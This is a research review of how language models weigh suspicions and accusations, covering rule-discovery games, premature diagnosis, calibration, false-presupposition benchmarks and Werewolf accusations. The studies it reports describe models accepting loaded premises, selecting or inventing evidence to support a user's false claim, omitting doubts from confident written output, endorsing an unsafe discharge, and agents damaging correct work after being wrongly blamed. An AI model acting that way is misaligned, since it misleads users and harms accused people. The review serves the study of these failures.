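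Chen and colleagues tested the difference more directly with their logical formulas. Under the ordinary prompt, none of seven models found any valid formula with more than three operators, such as "and" or "not". The researchers then asked for formulas of each length in turn. Grok-4 found 17% of the long ones, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.3 70B found 3.4% each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o still found none. The published percentages fit a set of 29 long formulas. If that is the number, 3.4% would be a single formula, and only Grok-4 improved more than slightly. A different prompt might have worked for the three models that found none, so their results don't prove that they can't find long formulas. When asked for each length in turn, GPT-5 also found fewer short formulas, and its overall recovery fell from 38.5% to 30.8%.

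An experimenter could test the same distinction on an accusation by asking a model about one file in three separate conversations: what explains the payments, what innocent explanations there could be, and whether an instalment contract would account for them. If the model mentions a contract only in the second conversation, it can produce the explanation but has to be asked for innocent ones. If it recognises the contract as an explanation only when the experimenter names it, it has to be given the idea. If it dismisses the contract even then, the fault is in how it compares explanations.

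There appears to be no published study of this kind, and none that measures how often a model mentions an innocent explanation unprompted when it reads an account of suspected wrongdoing. The closest studies grade the models' verdicts. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), for example, reports that models reading computer logs flagged a lot of harmless activity as possible attacks, apparently in reaction to odd names and high volumes. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) counts how often an auditing model names a culprit. Neither test shows whether the model had considered an innocent explanation.

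### Positive testing

Evidence about how models test a guess is better, and much of it builds on an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule but didn't tell them the rule, which was any three numbers in increasing order. To find the rule, they proposed other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted.

Someone who sees 2-4-6 may guess "even numbers increasing by two" and test it with 8-10-12. The answer is yes, which makes the person more confident, but 8-10-12 also fits the real rule, so the test couldn't have shown that the guess was wrong. Testing 1-2-3 could have, because it breaks the guessed rule and still gets a yes. Choosing cases that fit one's guess is called positive testing. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of Wason's 29 participants got the rule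 right on their first announcement. Those six had made 1.79 tests that broke their guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for participants whose first announcement was wrong.

Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed in 1987 that positive testing isn't always a mistake. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out Klayman and Ha's argument case by case. If the guess is narrower than the real rule, as in Wason's game, every case that fits the guess also fits the rule, so positive tests can never refute it. If the guess is broader than the rule, only positive tests can refute it. For example, someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "even numbers increasing by two" will discover the error by testing 1-2-3 and being told that it doesn't fit the rule.

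A reviewer who suspects the supplier of splitting invoices might search the ledger for more payments just under $10,000. Such payments would be expected under fraud, but also under a long instalment contract. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the search finds more of them in 60% of the fraudulent accounts with the pattern and 50% of the innocent ones. The table compares this search with the earlier one for a signed instalment contract, again starting from a 9% probability of fraud.

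| Query | Yes, if fraudulent | Yes, if innocent | Fraud after a yes | Fraud after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there more payments just under the limit? | 60% | 50% | 11% | 7% |
| Is there a signed instalment contract? | 5% | 90% | under 1% | 49% |

Asking about the contract helps distinguish the hypotheses because the probability of a given answer differs greatly between them. Searching for more payments barely distinguishes them and can mislead a reviewer. A reviewer who gives a fourth payment as much weight as the first three combined will multiply the odds of fraud by ten again and put its probability at about 50%.

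Asking whether the supplier hid the full price from the director is a positive test of the fraud hypothesis. The question separates fraud from an instalment contract well, whether or not the reviewer expects a yes, because under an instalment contract the director would have approved the full price.

Wason's game is also limited in what it can show about suspicion, because the experimenter gives the result of every test, while a reviewer of payments has to find it out. The guess "payments just under the limit are split invoices" is probably too broad, so a positive test, which means checking what another such payment was for, could refute it. Searching the ledger only finds the payment, and the reviewer must still learn what it was for.

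### Rule-discovery games with language models

Jhaveri and colleagues ran a version of Wason's game on 11 models, counting the same model with its reasoning mode on and off as two. Each played 80 games of up to 45 tests. All 11 made more tests that fitted their guess than tests that went against it. They found the rule in between 6% and 73% of games, and models that tested against their guess more often tended to find it more often. The choice of tests doesn't fully explain success, though, because turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 23% to 34% even as its ratio of tests against its guess to tests that fitted it fell from 0.72 to 0.19.

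The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. With the first, the model had to propose a triple that was opposite to the last one in some respect. With the second, it had to track two rules, the hidden one and its complement. The paper's main finding is that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but those figures match only the six models that reasoned before answering. In the published results, the other five averaged 19% without either prompt, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

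Where a prompt helped, the model could evidently construct better tests but hadn't been doing so. Training results also support this. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on tests that the same models had produced under the opposites prompt, and the models then did about as well without the prompt as they had with it.

Bertolazzi and colleagues replaced the numbers with words. A model might see the names of three vertebrates when the hidden category is "animal", and it has 20 turns to identify the category. GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the 12 models, solving 75% of games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Among models without extended reasoning, 66 to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of these models solved 41% of games. The researchers drew the examples from a narrower category than the hidden one so that positive testing would usually fail. The game is therefore a good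 measure of how much models rely on positive testing, but a poor guide to how much harm this does when a suspicion is too broad.

Some failures had more to do with which rules the models guessed than with how they tested them. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it tried at least one rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. Better testing can rule out such a guess, but the model still has to think of the right category.

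### Choosing evidence and using it

In an investigation, unlike a rule game, there may be several specific possible causes from the start. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested models in this situation using 60 simulated organisms, each with 20 invented genes and one hidden fault. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, ran experiments on the organisms and then named the fault. In 43 organisms, a different fault would have produced the same symptoms, but at least one available experiment could distinguish the two.

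Only 24% of the experiments the models chose for these organisms could separate the true fault from a rival, compared with 19% of experiments picked at random. The models ran enough experiments that 91% of sessions included at least one such experiment, but only 30% of those sessions ended in the right diagnosis. In one session, the model suspected gene G008 and tested it in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008, but the model still gave G008 as its diagnosis 14 experiments later. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports similar behaviour in a task about equations, where models often settled on their first hypothesis and read new evidence as support for it.

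To find the step that failed, Gogleva and colleagues showed all seven models the same records of finished experiments. When the prompt gave two candidate faults and the result that each one predicted for every experiment, the models chose correctly 88 to 100% of the time. Without the predictions, they chose correctly 51 to 74% of the time. So the models could find and interpret the decisive result, but they had trouble predicting what results each fault would produce. A reviewer has to make the same kind of prediction about the supplier, by working out what the files would contain if there were an instalment contract. This may be easier for models than the genetics, since their training data includes a great deal about invoices and nothing about genes invented for the study.

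When two faults predicted almost the same reading, the models also recognised that the result favoured neither in only 30 to 53% of cases, and usually picked the fault whose prediction was numerically closer to the actual reading. Counting a fourth payment of $9,800 against the supplier would be a similar mistake.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied how starting with a wrong guess affects a model's search. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and asked questions such as who wrote a certain work. In some trials, the user also named the wrong person, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. The table shows, in percentage points, how much this lowered the rates at which the model answered correctly, found a document supporting the right answer in its search results, and opened such a document.

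| Model | Correct answers | Contrary document found | Contrary document opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. The two GPT models mostly failed to find the contrary evidence, and Qwen3-Next often found it but did not open it. The last three models in the table usually read it but still answered wrongly more often. Part of the GPT result may come from the search tool, which matches keywords, so a query that repeats the wrong name returns documents about that person. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the model stated its own guess before searching, so the experiment is better evidence that a user's guess can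 misdirect a search than that a model's own guess can.

Models can also be less likely to switch to a productive line of search after pursuing an unproductive one. Xiao and Yu began some searches with a record of ten steps towards a dead end, and others with an equally long record of neutral steps. Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search 63.5 points less often with the dead-end record than with the neutral one. Seven other models switched 4 to 17 points less often, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

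In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu told the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering a user who had guessed wrongly. Qwen3-Next opened contrary documents 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened contrary documents hardly more often, which suggests that the instruction changed how it weighed what it read. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

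## Stopping before the evidence is sufficient

A model that has thought of several explanations and looked for evidence to distinguish between them still has to decide when it has seen enough. Committing too soon is called premature closure, which doctors have studied for longer than AI researchers have. *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* calls it the most frequent explanation for diagnostic errors. According to *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Graber and colleagues analysed 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine and found that faulty thinking contributed to about three quarters of them, sometimes together with organisational problems. The most common thinking fault was premature closure.

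Medicine is also the field where researchers can best measure this mistake. A biopsy or scan often settles the diagnosis, and someone who knows the answer can then go back through the record and mark the first point at which the findings justified it. A diagnosis made before that point is premature even if it is right. This is rarely possible with suspicions of wrongdoing, because even when a court or an auditor eventually establishes what happened, it is seldom clear from the file which document made the evidence sufficient.

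### Questions with the right answer removed

A simpler test uses questions with no correct option. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, took 990 multiple-choice questions from MedQA (based on US medical licensing exams) and AfriMed-QA (from medical schools across Africa) and removed the correct option from half of them. They told five models to choose the best answer, or to abstain if no option was appropriate. The table shows how often the models chose an option when none was correct, which they call the false-action rate.

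| Model | MedQA, ordinary prompt | MedQA, safety prompt | AfriMed-QA, ordinary prompt | AfriMed-QA, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 48% | 53% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 42% | 68% | 47% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 29% | 73% | 34% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 53% | 74% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 65% | 82% | 66% |

The safety prompt added a rule that the model must abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct, along with the statement "It is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess." The average false-action rate fell from about 70% to 48% on both collections. On the questions that still had a right answer, four of the models lost only one percentage point of accuracy on average, while Grok 3, which improved most on the unanswerable questions, lost more.

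If those four models had been unable to tell the two kinds of question apart, abstaining more often would have removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. They evidently had some ability to recognise when no option fitted, but used it less under the ordinary prompt.

Unlike an unfinished investigation, these questions include all the patient's details but leave out the true explanation. A model that answers anyway is choosing the best from an inadequate set of explanations, like the reviewer who compared fraud only with coincidence. The exam format probably raises the rates somewhat, because exam questions normally have an answer and because removing the best treatment from a list may leave a defensible second-best one.

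*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests whether models conclude that something doesn't exist because the records don't mention it, a mistake that is more likely in a search of a company's files. That conclusion is sound only if the records are complete. Models saw pairs of matched cases, in which the correct answer was "no" when the evidence was complete and "unknown" when it was partial. All three models had a higher rate of unjustified "no" answers than of unjustified "unknown" ones, and they often answered "no" to both cases in a pair. Encouraging them to abstain reduced unjustified "no" answers only by increasing unjustified "unknown" ones. The safety prompt's small downside in medical exams may therefore depend on the questions, since a model can be highly confident of most exam answers it gets right.

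In the supplier example, failing to find a signed instalment contract raised the probability of fraud from 9% to 49% when the search covered all the files. If the model could open only a random half of the files, it would find only half as many of the contracts, and a failed search would raise the probability only to 15%. A model that treated the partial files as complete would put the probability at 49%, more than three times too high.

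### The point at which a diagnosis becomes justified

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) divided 1,050 published case reports into single findings, about 26 per case. A model sees ten candidate diagnoses and receives one finding at a time. After each finding, it either waits or submits a final diagnosis. They marked the evidence as sufficient at the first finding that leaves only one candidate compatible with everything so far.

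In one case, a 56-year-old man has gradually lost hearing in his right ear. The first eight findings, including hearing tests and exploratory surgery, fit more than one diagnosis. The ninth, a microscope examination showing branched fungal threads, leaves a fungus ball in the middle ear as the only possible diagnosis.

Feng and colleagues kept a case only if three AI models placed this point at the same finding. Five graduate researchers with medical backgrounds then reviewed 200 of these cases, and a majority judged the marking accurate in 94% of them.

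The researchers tested nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi families, and the table shows five of them. The "never answered" column is calculated from the published rates. The last column shows how often the models answered too early when they could reason at length before each reply.

| Model | Too early | As soon as sufficient | Later | Never answered | Too early, with reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
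| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 37% | 10% | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37% | 46% | 9% | 9% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 27% | 11% | 37% | 97% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 44% | 7% | 34% | not tested |

The smallest model almost always answered too early. Some of the more capable models answered early much less often, but they gave no answer in about a third of cases even after seeing all the evidence. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 answered early in 11% of cases and gave no answer in 60%. Rates for a single model can also vary between experiments. Kimi K2.6 answered early in 17% of cases in the first experiment and 50% in the later one.

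Reasoning at length made early answers far more common. All seven models tested with extended reasoning answered early in at least 94% of cases, and six of them submitted less accurate diagnoses than before. DeepSeek's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Feng and colleagues don't establish why this happened, and proprietary models may behave differently. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning will make a model wait for more evidence before it accepts a suspicion.

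The models were often capable of the right diagnosis. Feng and colleagues took the cases in which a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too early and, in a new conversation, showed the same model the findings up to the point where the evidence became sufficient. Depending on the model, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 49.2 to 78.4% of these cases. The researchers also reran every case with an early answer, blocking any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on these cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, with Qwen3-32B going from 33% to 62%. In 2 to 6% of cases, a model that had originally been right gave a wrong diagnosis after waiting. Nobody could use this block on a live case, because it relies on knowing in advance when the evidence will be sufficient, but it measures how much accuracy the models lost by answering early.

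Between 10 and 47% of the early answers were correct, although as accusations they would still have been false attributions.

Early stopping also makes the outcome depend on the order of the evidence. When Feng and colleagues shuffled the findings that came before the evidence was sufficient, the outcome changed in 29 to 53% of cases. Much of this happened because a different order led the model to stop at a different place. When the model reached the decisive finding in both orders, the outcomes differed in 4 to 21% of cases.

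The researchers also added findings that supported a wrong diagnosis, each in a weak and a strong version. In the ear case, the strong version was a pressure test that suggested fluid behind the eardrum. Strong findings added early in the record raised the probability that models gave the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 points more than weak ones did. A difference of 4 to 13 points remained after the models had seen all the evidence, including the decisive finding. A rumour near the start of a file could likewise still count against the supplier after the model has read the signed contract.

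Feng and colleagues then built a system that works even when the point of sufficiency is unknown. The model proposes a diagnosis, and a separate call to the same model checks whether the findings favour it over other diagnoses. A program confirms that the cited findings are in the record. The model can also look up findings that distinguish easily confused diseases in a reference collection compiled from other case reports. Accuracy rose by 12 to 51 points in the five models tested.

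The reference collection prevented more early answers than the check did in four of the five models, while the check helped Claude Opus 4.8 more. On a sample of 200 cases, Qwen3.8-27B answered early 52.5% of the time with neither aid, 47% with only the check and 19.5% with only the collection. The general pattern fits Gogleva and colleagues' finding, using simulated organisms, that models chose well between two faults once they had the predictions for each. A similar aid for reviewing payments would list the facts that distinguish an instalment contract from invoice-splitting, such as whether the director approved the full price.

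### Ending the search too soon

Feng and colleagues' test supplies each new finding whether or not the model asks for it. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) instead made models request each piece of information, as a model searching a company's files would have to. It tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds from the first appointment to long-term treatment. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68%.

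Models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, where they made fewer than two requests on average. The last round contained the genetic results needed to choose a treatment. Models that obtained more of the information tended to score higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), but asking for more may not have caused the higher scores, since a model that knows more medicine may also know better what to ask for. Models were weakest at listing and weighing alternative diagnoses, averaging 44%, compared with 67% for the main diagnosis.

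Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (66%) were still not fully right in the last round. That figure overstates how often early errors persisted, because the last round required a more specific diagnosis. About half of the diagnoses that were fully right in the first round also fell short of the new standard. Models usually named the right broad disease but not the subtype that the later results revealed. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

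The written reasoning showed little sign of these failures. Another language model rated 91% of the reasoning as high quality and found errors such as premature closure in only 9% of it. Braitsch and colleagues had excluded incomplete investigation and wrong diagnoses from its list of errors because they measured those separately. Still, a manager who reads a model's case against a supplier may find nothing wrong with the argument even though the model never opened the contracts folder.

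### Stated confidence

One safeguard against premature accusations would be to let a model act only when its stated probability of wrongdoing is high enough. This requires the model to be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and asked them to state their confidence. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

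The average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. In one set of questions, the model is told only a person's sex and that they have reached a certain age. It guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years. The true probability comes from US life tables. When a guess had to be within one year, the models claimed a 34.2% chance of being right, but the true chance was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they claimed 80.5%, but the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but by less than the true probability did.

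A suspicion based on a few ambiguous facts resembles the hard questions. Suppose a company told a model to report suppliers only when the probability of fraud exceeded 30%. If the model overestimated that probability by the same amount as on the hard questions, it would report suppliers whose true probability of fraud was around 10%. The models built for reasoning were much better calibrated on the life-expectancy questions, averaging 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while the others averaged 66.5% and 52.8%. Newer models may be less overconfident, at least on questions like these.

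This seems to conflict with Feng and colleagues' finding that reasoning made confidence less reliable. With reasoning on, their Qwen models gave nearly all the probability to one diagnosis and were usually wrong. The difference in method probably explains part of the conflict. Michael and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a number, whereas Feng and colleagues measured the probability of the words the model would write next. Once a model has written "the answer is C" in its reasoning, "C" becomes the likely next word, however doubtful the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues noticed this problem in their own data and relied on stated confidence instead. The difference in method doesn't explain why the reasoning models in Feng and colleagues' test submitted diagnoses so early.

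### Alarming cues and escalation

Handler and colleagues also tested the five models on 861 health conversations from HealthBench, a collection that physicians helped write and grade. In 181 of them, the model needed more context but nothing suggested danger. Models closed prematurely in 73 to 96% of these. In another 180, context was also missing but the situation might have been urgent, and models closed prematurely in only 5 to 36%. Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of risk much better than they recognise missing information.

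However, the two rates measure different behaviour. In the low-risk conversations, premature closure meant answering without asking for clarification. In the urgent ones, it meant giving advice that didn't include appropriate escalation, such as telling the patient to seek emergency care. A model could have scored perfectly in the urgent group by sending every patient to hospital without asking a question. The lower rate in that group shows that an alarming cue changed the models' advice, but not that the models identified missing information.

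For these conversations, the safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care if the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty if they lacked information. It reduced the average rate of premature closure across all 861 conversations from about 30% to 23%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate and was also the main judge of the answers, although a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, mostly agreed with it.

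Even when a case includes alarming signs, a model may go along with a user who has already decided what to do. In one of 191 queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers, the user described a five-year-old with strong signs of appendicitis and told the model to write notes discharging the child with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the plan with and without the safety prompt. Across all 191 queries, the models' rates of premature closure ranged from 59 to 91% with the ordinary prompt and from 51 to 82% with the safety prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate on these queries but the highest on the exam questions, so even within medicine, a model's result on one kind of task doesn't reliably predict its result on another.

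Applying the urgent-case result to suspicion is riskier still, because escalation has different consequences. A patient who goes to hospital unnecessarily loses some time, and the visit produces the missing evidence. A supplier whom a model reports to the police may lose customers even if an investigation later clears the company. Let *c* be the cost of escalating a harmless case and *m* the cost of failing to escalate a serious one. Escalating has the lower expected cost when the probability that the case is serious exceeds

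*c* / (*c* + *m*)

The threshold is 2% if missing an emergency is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, but 50% if reporting an innocent supplier is as bad as missing a guilty one. The three payments of $9,800 have a 9% probability of fraud, which would justify escalation under the first threshold but not the second. A model that has learned to escalate whenever it sees something alarming could therefore do well on the medical test but make false accusations in a company.

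Asking the accounts department for the contract is also escalation, and it resembles ordering a medical test much more than calling the police does. How agents choose between these steps is a separate question, which only experiments that let them report people can answer.

The low-risk result may carry over more directly. A user who asks in a neutral tone why a supplier sent three similar invoices has left out important context without giving any sign of danger. Judging by the medical evidence, a model would probably answer without asking about a contract. Medical questions can't show whether it would favour fraud or instalments as the explanation. Tests of verdicts on insufficient criminal evidence are a better guide to that.

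Feng and colleagues' cases also differ from many suspicions because waiting always brings the decisive finding, whereas a company's files, for example, may never contain one. The accident and vehicle-defect investigations that Bi and colleagues collected are closer to such suspicions, since official investigators left many of them undetermined. When asked to keep a written ledger of its hypotheses and the evidence for each, an untrained 9-billion-parameter model left 18% of the undetermined cases open, about the same as the 19% it left open without the ledger.

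The model did better when Bi and colleagues followed training on worked investigations with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the correct decision to close a case or leave it open. It then closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the others open. A rule based only on the type of investigating agency would have done about as well, because some agencies determine a cause far more often than others. But the trained model also averaged 74% when they compared cases from the same source, where that rule would score 50%. When they instead rewarded the quality of its conclusions, as judged by another language model, the trained model learned never to close a case.

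## Accepting an accusation because the question contains it

In most of the experiments so far, the model formed its own hypothesis or was given a guess that the user admitted might be wrong. People often state suspicions with less hesitation. If a user asks about a club's accounts, "Did the treasurer hide the payments?", the model can answer yes, no or that the accounts don't show it. But if the user asks, "Why did the treasurer hide the payments?", the question already contains the accusation, as did the earlier one about why a supplier split its invoices. The model then has to challenge the question to give any answer other than yes.

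In linguistics, a presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. It usually remains when the sentence is negated or turned into a question. "The treasurer regrets hiding the payments", "The treasurer doesn't regret hiding the payments" and "Does the treasurer regret hiding the payments?" all presuppose that the treasurer hid them. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) cites research in which people processed presuppositions faster and less critically than direct claims, and often found them more persuasive.

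Hearers often accept a presupposition that is new to them, which linguists call accommodation. This is usually sensible. If someone says she has to take her dog to the vet, nobody asks her to prove that she has a dog. Sieker and colleagues point out that a penguin would be harder to accept. The presupposition that a treasurer hides payments is also plausible enough for a hearer to accept, but it harms the treasurer if it is wrong.

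### False, unverified and stipulated premises

The right response depends on the evidence the model has about the premise. If the club's minutes show that the treasurer presented the payments to the committee, the premise is false, and the model should correct it. If the model has only the ledger, the premise is unverified, and the model should explain that the ledger doesn't show whether anyone hid anything. A user may also be entitled to stipulate the premise. For example, a novelist can decide that a fictional treasurer hid the payments, and the model would be misreading the task if it objected.

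Accusations are usually unverified when they reach a model, because the user rarely supplies a file that settles them. Most benchmarks test false premises instead, since it is easier to mark an answer when the truth is known. Some do not clearly separate false premises from unverifiable ones. *MultiHoax* (2025), a dataset of false-premise questions, criticises an earlier method that swapped names in existing questions, because it was unclear which kind of premise the swap produced. If the accusation against the treasurer is merely unverified, the model should answer "nothing here shows that he hid them" rather than "he didn't hide them".

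*PROSE* (2026), a study of guilty bias in predicting criminal verdicts, includes a condition in which the model reads only that the defendant is accused of an offence. The correct answer is that the facts provided don't establish guilt. When the case description is fuller, a model may also mistake the prosecution's account for neutral fact.

### Models that know the premise is false

Research on false premises predates current models. CREPE, a dataset from 2023, uses questions people asked on a Reddit forum. FalseQA, from the same year, is a dataset that its makers used to train models to reject false premises.

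Sieker and colleagues tested three models with 1,104 German questions that placed a party leader at a rival party's conference. One question was whether the audience had applauded when Janine Wissler, a leader of the Left party, stopped her magic show at the conference of the far-right AfD. The researchers chose premises so implausible that they expected people to reject them. GPT-4o rejected the premise in 84% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 16% and Mistral 7B in 2%.

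*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025), a second study by the same team, used more believable premises and also tested the models on the underlying facts. It took German parties' positions from a voting-advice website and asked about each one directly ("Is it true that the party is in favour of this?") and in loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that a party wanted to replace the euro, when in fact the party didn't want to. GPT-4o answered 76.5% of the direct questions correctly but rejected the false premise in only 38.1% of its answers to loaded ones. Ignorance explains only part of this gap. Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three of its attempts for only 53% of the loaded questions. That standard is strict, since a model that independently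 rejected the premise 81% of the time would also meet it for about 53% of questions. But the result shows that a model can answer direct questions about a fact correctly and still fail to correct a question that presupposes the opposite.

A preference for agreeing may contribute. GPT-4o got 89.5% of the direct questions right when the correct answer was yes and 63.6% when it was no. Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this preference to the way people avoid contradicting each other to save face.

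Newer models show a similar gap when asked about things that don't exist. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined parts of real names into more than 60,000 invented ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Some of their questions left open whether the thing existed, and others presupposed that it did. The table shows how often models failed to abstain when asked about invented technical terms. For the last two questions, failing to abstain generally meant describing something that doesn't exist.

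| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | Where was it discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2% | 41% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |

Some models do not show this gap. Llama made fewer mistakes when asked where a term came from than when asked whether it existed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally badly on "exist" and "mean" questions about invented events and works. Still, several models that could recognise an invented term when asked directly explained it when the question presupposed it. *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that read images also struggle to recognise false premises.

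A model that says a ledger doesn't show whether a treasurer hid payments might still supply a motive when asked why he hid them. A user can guard against this by asking whether he did it before asking why.

### Reasoning and the strength of the request

Reasoning before answering helps somewhat. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim with citations. The table compares each model's results with reasoning on and with reasoning off or minimal, averaged over all five strengths.

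| Model | Contradicted false claims, without → with reasoning | Confirmed true claims, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45% → 58% | 64% → 75% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 55% → 67% | 77% → 70% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 60% → 66% | 80% → 77% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63% → 68% | 74% → 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72% → 73% | 70% → 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% → 74% | 87% → 86% |

All six models contradicted more false claims when they used reasoning, but the two Qwen models also confirmed fewer true ones. Part of Qwen 3 8B's improvement may therefore come from disagreeing more often with any claim, true or false. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash also confirmed more true claims.

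Models still complied more with stronger requests. When the user demanded an article, models with reasoning left 37 to 70% of false claims unchallenged. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning. In 43%, it selected supporting facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always because the user had asked for a piece of writing.

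Users also ask models to write documents that assume an accusation is true. A request for a memo to the committee on how the treasurer hid the payments is of the stronger kind. If the model behaves as it did in these tests, it may doubt the premise in its reasoning but leave that doubt out of a confident memo, which is all the committee would see.

### Accusations against a person

The closest test of an accusation against a person uses Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hiding among them. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, all from games between language models. They then put 40 configurations of openly available models in the position of a villager watching the game. Each model rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly villager)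 to +3 (strongly wolf), read the message, and then gave the change in each rating.

A direct accusation from a villager made the target seem more wolf-like by 0.98 points on average, compared with 0.74 for one from a wolf. When the accuser only voiced a suspicion, the shifts were 0.49 for villagers and 0.30 for wolves. When the model already trusted the accuser, wolves were about as persuasive as villagers, with shifts of 0.96 and 0.94.

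Some of this is reasonable, because the observing model doesn't know who the wolves are, and an accusation from a player it has good reason to trust is evidence. If that player turns out to be a wolf, the mistake was in trusting the player. The response to distrusted accusers is harder to defend. A wolf benefits when the others suspect a villager, so an accusation from a likely wolf should, if anything, make its target look more innocent. On average, the models still became slightly more suspicious of the target. Only those with at least 30 billion parameters became less suspicious when the distrusted accuser really was a wolf, and by just 0.12 points.

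Accusing someone also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for wolves. If this carried over to a workplace dispute, the first person to complain would gain credibility just by complaining. The game may exaggerate these effects because it always includes guilty players. Yang and colleagues also did not test any closed frontier models.

The design of *SWAY* (2026) comes close to real accusations. It uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each post is shown in two versions, one where the user says the poster is to blame and one where the user says the poster isn't, with three levels of certainty from "maybe" to "certain". The facts stay the same, so any difference between the model's two answers comes from the user's assertion. The same method would work for the treasurer example.

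*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines cases where a user blames an AI agent for a fault in work that is correct. The agent cannot verify the accusation because the evidence that would refute it is outside the files the agent can open. The agent should leave the work alone and ask for that evidence, but, as the paper's full title indicates, agents can damage correct work instead.

### Accusers with a motive

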